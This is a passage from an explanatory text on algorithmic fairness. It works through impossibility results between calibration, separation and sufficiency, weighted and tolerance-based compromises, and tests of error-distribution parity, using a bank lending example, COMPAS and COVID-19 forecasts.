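| Average score of people who do not repay | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Average score of the whole group | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Each group's averages satisfy that group's equation, but the averages differ between the groups. On average, people who will repay score less than half as high in group B as in group A.

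The proof uses calibration only to establish that each group's average score equals its base rate. An even weaker condition, base-rate tracking, is enough. It requires only that the gap between the groups' average scores equal the gap between their base rates. Under the balance conditions, the gap in average scores is 0.3(m₁ − m₀). This equals the base-rate gap of 0.3 only if m₁ − m₀ = 1, so the score is again perfect. Matsui Smola and Smola's proof also covers this case.

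Kleinberg and colleagues add that equal average scores across whole groups conflict with calibration, and also with the two balance conditions together. The second claim needs an exception for useless scores, as does the conflict between independence and separation. If everyone in both groups scores 0.35, the groups' average scores are equal both overall and within each outcome.

### Exceptions and human judges

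Perfect prediction is a demanding exception because it requires that people with the same recorded features all have the same outcome. If some applicants with identical records repay and others do not, no method that relies on those records can predict perfectly.

Equal base rates allow all three criteria to hold at once but do not guarantee it. If half of each group repaid, the bank could satisfy all three by giving everyone a score of 0.5, but that score would not help it predict who will repay. A more informative score can violate separation even when base rates are equal. In the earlier example with equal base rates, the bank could divide group A into people with an 80% or 20% chance of repaying, but group B only into people with a 60% or 40% chance. Those scores are calibrated, but people who repay have an average score of 0.68 in group A and 0.52 in group B.

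A more practical option is to apply the two criteria to different predictions, since the proofs apply only when both concern the same one. A bank can keep a calibrated score, which satisfies sufficiency, and still make lending decisions with equal error rates across groups, which satisfies separation. With the earlier score, whose values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the bank can lend to everyone in group B who scores 0.6 and nobody who scores 0.1, for a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%. It can match both rates in group A by lending to a random 66.25% of the people who score 0.9 and a random 3.75% of those who score 0.1.

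The drawback is that the bank refuses about a third of the people in group A with a 90% chance of repaying, while it lends to everyone in group B with a 60% chance. The decisions themselves still violate sufficiency, because 86% of borrowers from group A repay, compared with 60% of those from group B. A claim that a system satisfies two criteria is therefore hard to assess unless the developer specifies which one applies to the score and which to the decision.

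Replacing the model with a person does not remove the conflict. The proofs for decisions use only the number of people in each group with each combination of decision and outcome, so they apply however the decisions were made. A judge's decisions about whom to detain before trial can be counted in the same way as COMPAS's predictions. If two groups reoffend at different rates and the judge makes both kinds of mistake, the judge's decisions must also violate separation or sufficiency. Kleinberg and colleagues make this point about systems of human decision-makers, and Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, makes it about any form of prediction.

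The violation may be harder to detect in a judge's record. Judges rarely write down a probability, so an auditor can usually test only their decisions, and nobody learns what detained defendants would have done if released. If a court abandons a risk tool because its error rates are unequal, the judges' error rates may therefore also be unequal, and the court can't measure them.

Miconi also warns against using the theorems to excuse real discrimination. The theorems show that an imperfect predictor will fail some fairness test when base rates differ, but not that a particular failure was unavoidable or that no other tool could have reduced it. A lender who rejects qualified people out of prejudice also produces unequal error rates, which unequal base rates do not excuse.

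### Which separate measures can be equal together

When full criteria conflict, parts of them can still hold together. In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) worked out which combinations of seven common measures can be equal across two groups with different base rates. The measures are the selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate, positive predictive value, false omission rate, overall accuracy, and the ratio of false negatives to false positives. They call equality of this ratio "treatment equality". They use "predictive equality" for equal false omission rates, although other writers use it for equal false positive rates.

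Here, a combination of criteria counts as possible if the numbers of correct and mistaken decisions can still vary across a range of different base rates. Once the base rates are fixed, two counts can vary in each of the two groups, or four in total. Each measure that must be equal across the groups usually removes one of these four, so few such requirements can be combined.

All 21 pairs of measures turn out to be possible, but only five of the 35 sets of three, and no set of four. The five sets of three are easy to reproduce with the bank's population:

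| Measures that are equal | What makes this possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate | The true and false positive rates are the same number | A lottery that selects 40% of everyone |
| True positive rate, false positive rate, accuracy | The true positive and true negative rates are the same number | The bank's original rule, with both at 80% |
| True positive rate, positive predictive value, ratio of errors | The first two determine the third | The rule with the first two at 60% |
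| False positive rate, false omission rate, ratio of errors | The first two determine the third | The calibrated score with a threshold of 0.5, where the first two are 10% |
| Positive predictive value, false omission rate, accuracy | The positive and negative predictive values are the same number | Selecting 50% of A and 12.5% of B, with both values at 90% |

Seven more pairs are maximal, meaning that no third measure can be added to them. One is equal selection rates with equal positive predictive values. If the bank selects 200 people from each group, and 150 of those 200 repay, each group has a selection rate of 20% and a positive predictive value of 75%. But the bank then selects only 30% of the people in group A who would repay, compared with 75% in group B.

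With the five sets of three, this makes 12 maximal combinations. These include the lottery, which counts as possible because its selection rate can take any value. If a combination also had to allow informative decisions, the lottery would be excluded. Equal selection rates could then be combined with equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates, but not both, and there would be 13 maximal combinations: four sets of three and nine pairs.

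These results leave developers a limited choice of criteria to satisfy together. Miconi suggests equalising the positive predictive value, the true positive rate and the ratio of predicted to actual positives across groups. The rule with the first two at 60% does this, because it selects as many people in each group as will repay. COMPAS did not come close to this standard at ProPublica's cutoff. The number of Black defendants it rated higher-risk was 14% above the number who went on to reoffend, while the number of white defendants it rated higher-risk was 12% below.

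### Why a longer checklist cannot certify fairness

Matsui Smola and Smola proved that no finite list of tests can establish that two groups are alike in every respect a test could measure. They call this the Pokémon theorem, after the slogan about catching them all, because any such list leaves out some other test. An auditor who responds to the conflicts between criteria by approving any model that passes a long list of compatible tests could therefore miss a difference between groups.

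For example, the four-score model used earlier to explain independence would have passed a check of only its average scores and its selection rates at a threshold of 0.6, but it failed at a threshold of 0.9.

For the general result, Matsui Smola and Smola treat a criterion as a function of a person's data, and count it as satisfied if the function has the same average in both groups. An equal selection rate fits this description, with a function that is 1 for people the model selects and 0 for everyone else. The proof then has three steps:

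1. Represent each group's data as a point in a space with very many dimensions, and draw an arrow δ from one group's point to the other's. Each criterion is a direction in this space, and the difference it measures between the groups is how far δ extends in that direction.
2. If the groups satisfy every criterion on the list, all of those directions are at right angles to δ.
3. The direction of δ itself is also a criterion. Since δ has some length, the groups differ in that direction, so they violate a criterion that was not on the list.

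The theorem assumes that the groups' data have different distributions and that the space is rich enough to give each distribution its own point. A kernel (a method of comparing data) that meets the second condition is called characteristic, and several standard kernels meet it. Unlike the conflicts between pairs of criteria, the theorem does not require unequal base rates.

When the data can take infinitely many values, no finite list of criteria can rule out all such differences. For a list of m criteria, we can divide the data into m + 2 regions and change the share of one group that falls in each. Satisfying the list and keeping the total at 100% imposes m + 1 conditions on these m + 2 changes, so we can always alter the group without violating any criterion on the list.

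The theorem proves less than its name suggests, because it equates fairness with identical distributions of data. Two groups of loan applicants may differ in age, occupation or the time of day they apply. Some function of these features will then have different averages in the two groups, but that function may not affect how the bank treats anyone. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the use case. They don't cover causal definitions of fairness or definitions that compare individuals.

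The theorem also does not prevent an auditor from establishing a particular criterion. For yes/no decisions, an auditor can check independence with one comparison, and either separation or sufficiency with two. If a score has only four possible values, equal selection rates at the three thresholds between them establish independence. More generally, an auditor can certify a whole class of criteria by checking a finite list of criteria from which the class is built. For example, if groups have equal averages for ten features, they also have equal averages for every weighted sum of those features.

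A useful score can also satisfy an infinite list of requirements, such as equal selection rates at every possible threshold or equal error rates at every possible threshold. But if an auditor demands both, the first conflict applies again, and only a useless score will pass.

In practice, a few criteria may capture most of the difference between two groups. Matsui Smola and Smola chose criteria mathematically to cover as much of the variation in the data as possible, and on the COMPAS data two were enough to make the remaining difference too small to measure. Those criteria are combinations of features without an obvious moral meaning, so satisfying them would not have answered either ProPublica or Northpointe.

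## How large the remaining violations must be

When base rates differ, an imperfect predictor must violate separation or sufficiency, but the theorems do not give the size of the violation. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* shows that, for yes/no outcomes and with suitable weights, the violations of the two criteria add up to a total that depends only on how accurate the score is and how unevenly the groups are spread across the two outcomes. A developer can shift violations from one criterion to the other but can reduce the total only by making the score more accurate.

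### The accounting identity

The identity applies to any score that is calibrated overall, meaning that a share s of all the people who score s have outcome 1. The score does not have to be calibrated within each group. Two sets of differences between the groups enter the sum:

- for sufficiency, the outcome rate in group A minus the rate in group B at each score
- for separation, the average score in group A minus the average in group B for each outcome

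Each difference is multiplied by a weight. The weight is the share of the population with that score or outcome, times group A's share of those people, times group B's share of them. A difference therefore counts for little where there are few people or where nearly all of them belong to one group. If V_suf and V_sep are the two weighted sums, then

V_sep + V_suf = MSE × [P(G = A | Y = 1) − P(G = A | Y = 0)].

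MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between score and outcome. Group A makes up 500 of the bank's 700 applicants who repay and 500 of the 1,300 who do not, so the term in brackets is 71.4% − 38.5%, or 0.330.

The proof uses the law of total covariance. If we sort people into classes, the covariance of two quantities equals the average covariance within the classes plus the covariance between the class averages. Let G be 1 for group A and 0 for group B.

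1. Sort people by score. The covariance of outcome and group inside the classes is V_suf. Because the score is calibrated overall, the average outcome at each score is the score itself, so the remaining part is the covariance of score and group. Hence Cov(Y, G) = V_suf + Cov(S, G).
2. Sort people by outcome. The covariance of score and group inside the classes is V_sep. If m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of people with outcomes 1 and 0, the remaining part is Var(Y) × (m₁ − m₀) times the term in brackets.
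3. Cov(Y, G) is Var(Y) times the term in brackets. Subtracting leaves V_sep + V_suf = Var(Y) × [1 − (m₁ − m₀)] times the term in brackets. For a score that is calibrated overall, m₁ − m₀ equals Var(S)/Var(Y) and the mean squared error equals Var(Y) − Var(S), so the factor in front is the mean squared error.

Step 1 also shows that V_suf is zero exactly when the gap between the groups' average scores equals the gap between their base rates, a condition called base-rate tracking.

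### The identity on two lending rules

The identity applies to yes/no decisions if each selected person's score is the overall repayment rate of the people selected, and each rejected person's score is the overall repayment rate of the people rejected. The bank's original 80/20 rule has equal error rates, and its 60/10 rule has equal predictive values.

| | 80/20 rule | 60/10 rule |
|---|---|---|
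| Score of people selected | 0.683 | 0.600 |
| Score of people not selected | 0.119 | 0.100 |
| Mean squared error | 0.1505 | 0.1650 |
| Total (error × 0.330) | 0.0496 | 0.0544 |
| Sufficiency: people selected | 0.0293 | 0 |
| Sufficiency: people not selected | 0.0203 | 0 |
| Separation: people who repay | 0 | 0.0129 |
| Separation: people who do not repay | 0 | 0.0415 |

The total for the 80/20 rule comes entirely from violating sufficiency, and the total for the 60/10 rule comes entirely from violating separation. For example, 80% of the people selected from group A repay, compared with 50% of those selected from group B, a difference of 0.3. The selected people make up 41% of the population, and 61% of them belong to A and 39% to B, so this entry in the total is 0.3 × 0.41 × 0.61 × 0.39, or 0.0293.

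The worst case is a score of 0.35 for everyone, which is calibrated overall but useless and has a total of 0.075. A perfect predictor has a total of zero. The totals for both lending rules are closer to 0.075 than to zero.

The identity also shows how the extra loans that produced the 60/10 rule changed the total violation. Before the bank lent to 300 randomly chosen people in group A who scored 0.1, its decisions violated both criteria, by a total of 0.0367. The random loans eliminated the violation of sufficiency but raised the total to 0.0544.

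### Violations that cancel

The terms of the identity can be positive or negative, so they can cancel even when the violations are large. In the earlier example with equal base rates, the scores are 0.8 or 0.2 in group A and 0.6 or 0.4 in group B. The average score in group A is 0.16 higher among people who repay and 0.16 lower among people who do not. These differences have equal weight, so they sum to zero, although the error rates differ by 20 percentage points between the groups.

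The total is therefore a lower bound on the combined absolute size of the violations, which can be much larger. An auditor should report each term as well as the sum.

Cancellation also weakens the paper's conclusion that accuracy and fairness are complements. Suppose the bank starts with equally poor data on both groups and can only divide each group into people with a 60% chance and people with a 40% chance. The groups then have the same error rates. Better data on group A alone would lower the mean squared error from 0.24 to 0.20, but would also create the 20-point gaps. More accuracy always brings the net total closer to zero, but it can make a particular gap larger.

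### What the identity adds to the COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's counts give a total violation of 0.0263 for COMPAS. Separation, ProPublica's criterion, accounts for 0.0147 of this and sufficiency for 0.0116, so separation was violated more, but not by a wide margin. Two thirds of the sufficiency part comes from low-risk ratings. A rating that carried no information would have had a total of 0.0289, so most of the problem was that the ratings predicted reoffending poorly.

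*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* reports two experiments on COMPAS and three other datasets. In the first, four kinds of model were given increasing numbers of features. The estimated total stayed close to the predicted value and fell as the models became more accurate, while the share from each term changed. Because an identity has to hold, the result mainly confirms that an auditor can estimate the terms from ordinary-sized samples after recalibrating the score and sorting it into 20 bins.

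The second experiment is more informative because it tested methods that developers use to make models fairer. Methods from two software libraries tended to reduce one kind of violation while increasing another, and the total usually grew because accuracy fell. Increasing a penalty on differences in average scores among people with the same outcome also reduced those differences but increased miscalibration. When the penalty covered only people who reoffended, the COMPAS gap among people who did not reoffend changed sign.

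### Calibration with one equal error rate

If a developer insists on calibration within groups, V_suf is zero and the whole total comes from violations of separation. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, asked whether such a score can still satisfy half of separation. They generalised the two error rates to scores. The generalised false positive rate is the average score of people with outcome 0, and the generalised false negative rate is 1 minus the average score of people with outcome 1.

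Calibration ties these rates together. In a group with base rate p,

p × false negative rate = (1 − p) × false positive rate.

On a graph of the two rates, each group's calibrated scores therefore lie on a straight line through the origin, with a slope that depends on the group's base rate. The lines of two groups with different base rates meet only at the origin, where the score is perfect. Otherwise, the groups can have the same false positive rate or the same false negative rate, but not both. Pleiss and colleagues extended this result to weighted sums of the two rates, proving that a calibrated score must be perfect if it equalises two different sums across the groups, and nearly perfect if it nearly equalises them.

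To equalise one error rate, the developer withholds information from the group with the lower rate. A random share of that group receives the group's base rate as its score, which preserves calibration. For example, the bank's calibrated score takes the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Among people who do not repay, the average score is 0.18 in group A and 0.15 in group B. If the bank gives a random 60% of group B a score of 0.2, the group's base rate, B's average rises to 0.18 and the false positive rates match.

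This harms the people in group B who would repay. Their average score falls from 0.40 to 0.28, while the corresponding average in group A stays at 0.82. Of the 200 people in group B who scored 0.6, about 120 now score 0.2 and lose their loans at a threshold of 0.5, although 72 of them would have repaid. The total violation rises from 0.0346 to 0.0386. Pleiss and colleagues showed that no other method can do better on error rates as long as the score for group A cannot improve.

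Sometimes a calibrated score cannot equalise even one error rate. To equalise the false negative rates, the bank would have to lower the average score of people in group A who repay from 0.82 to 0.40. But the lowest average a calibrated score can give them is 0.5, which is what everyone in group A would score if the bank ignored all information about individuals in that group.

On census records, the method equalised false negative rates for men and women when predicting income, but widened the gap in false positive rates. On heart-disease records from 906 adults, a weighted sum of the two error rates was already almost equal for middle-aged and older patients, so little had to change. On COMPAS, equalising the false positive rates was impossible, because the score for white defendants would have had to perform worse than predicting their base rate for everyone in the group. Pleiss and colleagues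 advise developers to choose either calibration or equal error rates in most cases, and to look for better data on the group with the higher error.

### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, reached a more hopeful result for COMPAS by requiring only that the score be calibrated within groups and the decisions have equal error rates. The bank example showed that a bank can meet both conditions by randomising separately in each group. Reich and Vijaykumar instead built the adjustment into the score, so that a decision-maker who applies one threshold to everyone produces equal error rates without knowing anyone's group.

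The condition for this is simple. Decisions can come from a calibrated score with threshold c if, in each group, at least a share c of the people selected have outcome 1 and less than a share c of the people rejected do. The bank's 80/20 rule meets this condition for any threshold above 20% and up to 50%. To build the score, the bank gives each person the repayment rate for their group and decision:

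| | Selected | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Score in group A | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Score in group B | 0.50 | 0.059 |

A lender who receives these scores and uses a threshold of 0.5 will make exactly the 80/20 decisions, but one with a threshold of 0.82 would reject everyone.

The criteria still conflict, but the score and the decisions now violate different ones. The score has a total violation of 0.0458, all of it from separation. People who repay have an average score of 0.68 in group A and 0.41 in group B. The decisions have a total violation of 0.0496, all of it from sufficiency.

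For other thresholds or better data, Reich and Vijaykumar use a two-stage procedure. The first stage finds, among the equal error rates that meet the condition, those that minimise the decision-maker's loss. The second finds the most accurate calibrated score that produces those rates, moving some people between scores at random. On COMPAS, with a cutoff of 0.54, the procedure removed the racial gaps in error rates and kept the score calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues could not equalise even one rate on COMPAS because they compared average scores, which depend on everyone's exact score, whereas an error rate for decisions depends only on who is above the threshold.

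In a lending test, a model used data from the Survey of Income and Program Participation, an American household survey, to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. The two groups were people educated beyond secondary school and people who were not. The lender required a score of about 0.9, and the procedure equalised only the true positive rates in this test.

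| Score | Lender's loss | True positive rate, more educated | True positive rate, less educated | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, all features | 0.517 | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.072 |
| Calibrated, with equal true positive rates | 0.532 | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.073 |
| Most accurate, without sensitive features | 0.591 | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.077 |

Equalising the true positive rates increased the lender's loss much less than leaving out the sensitive features did. Leaving out those features also hurt creditworthy people in both groups. Adding calibration to equal true positive rates did not increase the loss, which was 0.532 with or without it. The false positive rates still differed, at 29.9% for the more educated and 33.9% for the less educated.

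### Small tolerances

Few auditors need the rates to match exactly. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked how many combinations of rates become possible if small gaps are acceptable. They began with the true positive rate, the false positive rate and overall accuracy. If each may differ between groups by up to γ, and the base rates differ by Δ, the share of all pairs of error rates that qualify is

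4γ/Δ − 4γ²/Δ²,

as long as γ is at most half of Δ. The bank's base rates differ by 30 points, so with a tolerance of 5 points the share is 56%. This figure says little about usefulness, since a rule that decides by tossing a coin also qualifies.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for sufficiency, so Bell and colleagues then replaced it with the positive predictive value. This case has no simple formula, so they had a computer count the combinations of whole-percentage rates that were possible across all pairs of base rates. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations were possible as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both were near 50%.

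They also searched for examples in five real datasets. For each prediction task, an optimisation program looked for a set of people to select such that 30% of them were false positives and all three measures stayed within the tolerance. The table gives some of the results.

| Outcome predicted (groups) | Base rates | Share of people that could be selected |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default in Taiwan (sex) | 20.9% and 24.2% | Any |
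| Employment in New York (race) | 41.7% to 50.0% | Any |
| Travel time in New York (race) | 48.5% to 69.2% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes in Bangladesh (sex) | 44.8% and 90.1% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian exam result (sex) | 4.3% and 10.7% | None |
| German exam result (rural or urban) | 8.6% and 27.0% | None |

These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the program had access to the outcomes when it selected people. The experiment does not establish that a developer could find a model that makes the same selection from the features. Bell and colleagues argue that a model could make this selection, since a function could list the chosen people, but such a function cannot predict anything about new people.

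A tolerance is also easy to meet when the rates themselves are small. A program that selects 5% of the diabetes sample, with 70% of its selections correct, finds only about 6% of the people with diabetes, which leaves little room for a gap. The bank could use the same trick:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid loans | 75 | 40 |
| Failed loans | 40 | 24 |
| True positive rate | 15% | 20% |
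| False positive rate | 8% | 3% |
| Positive predictive value | 65.2% | 62.5% |
| False omission rate | 48.0% | 17.1% |

All three measures are within 5 points, but the bank now lends to only 115 of the 700 people who would repay. The tolerance test does not cover false omission rates, the other half of sufficiency, and these are 31 points apart.

When the test covers both sufficiency and separation, the weights in the accounting identity for the bank's population add up to at most 0.25 for sufficiency and 0.225 for separation. If none of the four gaps exceeded 5 points, the total could be at most 0.05 × 0.475, or 0.024, about half the total for the 80/20 rule. The mean squared error would then have to fall from 0.150 to 0.072. At the present level of accuracy, at least one of the four gaps must exceed 10 points. Small tolerances therefore help when base rates are close or predictions are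 good, and neither is true for the bank.

*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) uses integer programming to search for the best compromise. The method adjusts a model's predictions to keep violations of independence, separation and equal positive predictive values all small, with little loss of performance in the paper's experiments.

### Choosing a weighted compromise

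A decision-maker may instead want to weight the criteria. In *Beyond Incompatibility*, Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022) developed a method that takes three weights. One is for calibration within groups, and the other two are for equal average scores across groups, among people with the positive outcome and among people with the negative outcome. The researchers argue that this suits the law, which often requires courts to balance conflicting interests instead of giving one absolute priority.

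The method first makes three versions of each group's scores, each satisfying one criterion. It then finds a distribution between the three, closest to the versions with the largest weights, and moves each person's original score to its counterpart in that distribution. It measures distance using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement.

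If one weight is 1, the score satisfies that criterion exactly, but its violations of the other two may get worse. With mixed weights, it generally satisfies none of them exactly. A score of 0.6 may then no longer mean a 60% chance in either group, which is a problem for anyone who uses the score as a probability. Zehlike and colleagues could not rule out mathematically that a mixture makes all three violations worse, but this never happened in their experiments on artificial data, COMPAS and product rankings from the online shop Zalando.

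### The curve between separation and sufficiency

Choosing weights would be easier if the decision-maker could see every available compromise. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett (2025) studied how small the violation of sufficiency can be at each level of violation of separation. They measured violations by mutual information, which is how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Mutual information is never negative, so violations cannot cancel each other out.

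Written I(G; Y) for group and outcome, mutual information obeys its own accounting rule:

sufficiency violation = separation violation + I(G; Y) − I(G; S).

In the bank's population, I(G; Y) is 0.073 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Decisions under the 80/20 rule carry 0.024 bits of information about group, so the violation of sufficiency is 0.049 bits. Decisions under the 60/10 rule carry 0.278 bits, so the violation of separation is 0.205 bits. By this measure, the 60/10 rule's violation is about four times as large as the 80/20 rule's, although the two rules had nearly the same totals in the accounting identity.

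If group membership does not help predict the outcome once the features are known, the curve keeps falling until it reaches zero as the permitted violation of separation grows. It is also convex, so it is steepest at the start and flattens as it approaches exact sufficiency. A developer whose score is exactly calibrated within groups may therefore be able to greatly reduce the violation of separation by giving up a little calibration. The curve is convex because a developer can choose between two predictors at random and record which one was used, which makes each violation the average of the two predictors' violations.

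The result changes if the features carry less information about group than I(G; Y). A score computed from the features cannot carry more information about group than they do, so by the accounting rule every possible score must then violate sufficiency. Removing features that reveal the group can therefore make calibration within groups impossible, whatever the training method.

The same limit applies to any later processing. If the bank kept only its 80/20 decisions, they would carry 0.024 bits of information about group, while sufficiency would require at least 0.073. No further calculation on those decisions could satisfy sufficiency unless the bank added new information, such as group membership. By contrast, Benger and Ligett proved that later processing can never increase the violation of separation.

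### The curve between separation and utility

A compromise between separation and sufficiency may still predict badly, so the developer also needs to know how much usefulness is lost by enforcing separation. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* measures usefulness by the information that a prediction carries about the outcome, and finds the highest value possible for each level of separation violation. The curve of these values is concave if the developer may mix predictors at random and record which one is in use. Each further equal reduction in the violation then lowers the highest possible usefulness by at least as much as the one before. A mixture of two predictors can come arbitrarily close to any point on the curve.

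On marketing data from a Portuguese bank, the models kept most of their usefulness when a very small violation of separation was acceptable, but lost it quickly as the violation approached zero. A developer who has no legal or moral reason to demand exact equality can keep much more accuracy by allowing a small violation. A concave trade-off curve does not guarantee this on other data, since it can also be nearly straight.

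The paper also identifies a case where the trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose the features are related to group only through the outcome, as with the financial record in the lending example, and both groups occur at every outcome. Then any predictor that uses group membership to be more useful than the best predictor that ignores it must violate separation at least slightly.

### Why numerical outcomes can escape the conflict

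With more than two possible outcomes, separation and sufficiency can both hold even when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* gives an example that could describe a bank's loans. The outcome is the share of a loan that a borrower repays, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The bank's only feature shows whether this share will be above one half. The bank scores borrowers in the upper half 0.75 and the others 0.25, the average outcomes in the two halves. Group A makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome.

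The groups' average outcomes are 0.70 and 0.30. Yet people with the same score have the same distribution of outcomes in both groups, so sufficiency holds. People with the same outcome always have the same score, so separation holds too. The score is still far from perfect, because it can differ from the true share by up to 0.25.

The general form of the identity explains why. For numerical outcomes, the total is the covariance between two quantities that depend on the outcome: group A's share of the people with that outcome, and the outcome minus their average score. In the example, group A's share is constant within each half, and the errors within each half average zero, so the covariance is zero. With a yes/no outcome, an imperfect score that is calibrated overall is too high on average for people with outcome 0 and too low for people with outcome 1, so the covariance cannot be zero if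 group A's share differs between the two outcomes.

Benger and Ligett found a similar exception for an outcome with eight values. Three yes/no items are each positive with probability 1/2 in one group and 1/4 in the other, and the outcome is the exact pattern of answers. A prediction that gives only the number of positive items satisfies both criteria, because every pattern with the same number of positives is equally likely within each group.

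For numerical outcomes, accuracy is also less closely related to the total. The mean squared error gives only an upper limit: the absolute value of the total is at most the root mean squared error multiplied by the standard deviation of group A's share across outcomes. In the loan example, this limit is 0.058, but the total is zero. A more accurate score can have a larger total than a less accurate one.

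The two criteria conflict again if group A's share never changes direction as the outcome increases and the average score never changes by more than the outcome does. The second condition means that the outcome minus the average score never falls as the outcome rises. If both criteria hold, this difference and group A's share have a covariance of zero. Two quantities that each move in only one direction can have zero covariance only if one of them is constant, so either group is unrelated to the outcome or the score is perfect.

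The loan example meets the first condition but not the second, because the average score jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as the share repaid passes one half. A score that changes smoothly and pulls extreme cases towards the average has no such jump. For many ordinary regression models, the conflict will therefore remain whenever group A's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome.

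## Testing whether errors are distributed alike

A model that predicts a number, such as a house price or a credit limit, can be wrong by a little or a lot, and in either direction. Error-distribution parity requires these errors to follow the same distribution in every group. If R is the error, prediction minus outcome, the condition is

R ⊥ G.

In *Error Parity Fairness*, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) proposed this criterion, which they called error parity, and a procedure for testing it. Like separation, error parity compares predictions with outcomes, but the two conditions differ.

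### Equal average errors

An older and weaker requirement is only that the average error be the same in every group. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) trained linear regression models under this constraint so that the models would not overpredict for one group more than for another.

Suppose the bank sets a credit limit for each of its 2,000 applicants by predicting how much they can repay, and later learns the true amount. In group A, half the limits are $500 too high and half are $500 too low. In group B, half are $2,000 too high and half are $2,000 too low. The average error is zero in both groups, so the bank meets the older requirement. But its errors are four times as large in group B, so it violates error-distribution parity.

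Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, gave two warnings about comparing average errors that also apply to comparing whole distributions. If an employer underpays women and a model predicts every salary exactly, the model has no errors and passes the test, although it reproduces the underpayment. If a model instead predicts the men's average salary for everyone, it treats all employees alike but fails the test, because men's and women's recorded salaries differ.

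### Choosing the error measure

The auditor first has to decide what counts as an error. Gursoy and Kakadiaris describe four main options.

| Measure | When it is useful | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Signed difference | The direction and the absolute size both matter | Treats $1,000 the same on a small loan and a large one |
| Absolute difference | Only the size matters | Hides which group the model overpredicts |
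| Squared difference, with or without its sign | Large errors do disproportionate harm | A few extreme errors can decide the result |
| Percentage of the outcome | Outcomes vary greatly in size | Becomes huge for small outcomes and is undefined at zero |

Dividing by the average of the prediction and the outcome makes the percentage less sensitive to small outcomes.

Whether parity holds can depend on whether the error is signed or absolute. Under the bank's original yes/no decisions, the signed error is +1 for a false positive and −1 for a false negative. False positives and false negatives each make up 10% of group A, but they make up 16% and 4% of group B, so parity fails for the signed error. The absolute error is 1 for 20% of the people in each group, so parity holds for the absolute error.

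*Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Neal, Zhu and Young, 2021) found that automated valuations had larger errors relative to price in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in majority-white ones, because homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods sell for less. An error of $20,000 is 20% of the price of a $100,000 home but only 5% of the price of a $400,000 home. Veros, which sells automated valuations, found that the size of its own model's errors did not depend on an area's racial composition, according to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*. The Veros study also considered the homes' age and number of rooms, so the two audits may disagree because they differ in their models, their measures or the factors they took into account.

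Gursoy and Kakadiaris recommend repeating the analysis with every plausible measure and reporting all the results. Otherwise an auditor can try several measures and publish only the most convenient result.

### The two stages of the test

The first stage is the k-sample Anderson-Darling test, which checks whether the errors of any number of groups could come from the same distribution. Let F be the share of a group's errors that are no larger than some value, and H the same share for everyone. At each value, the test calculates

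(F − H)²/[H(1 − H)].

The k-sample Anderson-Darling test compares the cumulative distribution of each group's errors with H, the cumulative distribution of all groups' errors pooled together. At each pooled error, it squares the gap between the two distributions and divides by H(1 − H). It averages the results over the pooled errors, multiplies by the size of the group and adds up the totals for all groups. The denominator is smallest at the extremes, so the test is sensitive to differences in rare, large errors. A given gap counts about five times as much where H is 5% as where H is 50%. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses only the largest gap and is weak at detecting differences at the extremes.

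If the test rejects parity, the second stage tests how the error distributions differ by comparing each pair of groups on four statistics: the mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how prone it is to extreme values). For each statistic, the auditor records the gap between the groups, then shuffles the group labels thousands of times and recalculates the gap each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

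For credit limits, with errors measured as prediction minus outcome, the differences have these meanings:

| Statistic | Example | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Above zero for men, below zero for women | Men's limits are too high on average and women's too low |
| Variance | Larger for men, with equal means | Women get more consistent limits, while some men gain at the expense of others |
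| Skewness | Positive for men, negative for women | A few men get far too much credit and a few women far too little |
| Kurtosis | Higher for men | More men have extremely wrong limits, in one or both directions |

Skewness is the least intuitive of the four. Suppose 100 of 1,000 men get limits $900 too high and the other 900 get limits $100 too low, while the reverse is true for women. The errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $300 for both sexes. But the serious mistakes favour men and hurt women, even though most men are slightly worse off than most women. Neither skewness nor kurtosis alone shows which group the model favours.

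### The COVID-19 forecasts

Gursoy and Kakadiaris tried the procedure on forecasts of weekly new COVID-19 cases in American counties in 2021. They tested four models and an ensemble from a federal agency's forecasting programme, with at least 44,000 forecasts from each. They labelled a county white if its share of non-Hispanic white residents was above the national share of just under 60%, so a county that was 55% white fell into the other group. The study used percentage errors because counties differ greatly in population.

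| Model | Mean error, white counties | Mean error, other counties | Standard deviation, white counties | Standard deviation, other counties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia University | −9% | −6% | 40% | 46% |
| Facebook | −30% | −16% | 39% | 46% |
| Johns Hopkins University | 0% | 6% | 59% | 112% |
| University of Virginia | 0% | 3% | 55% | 66% |
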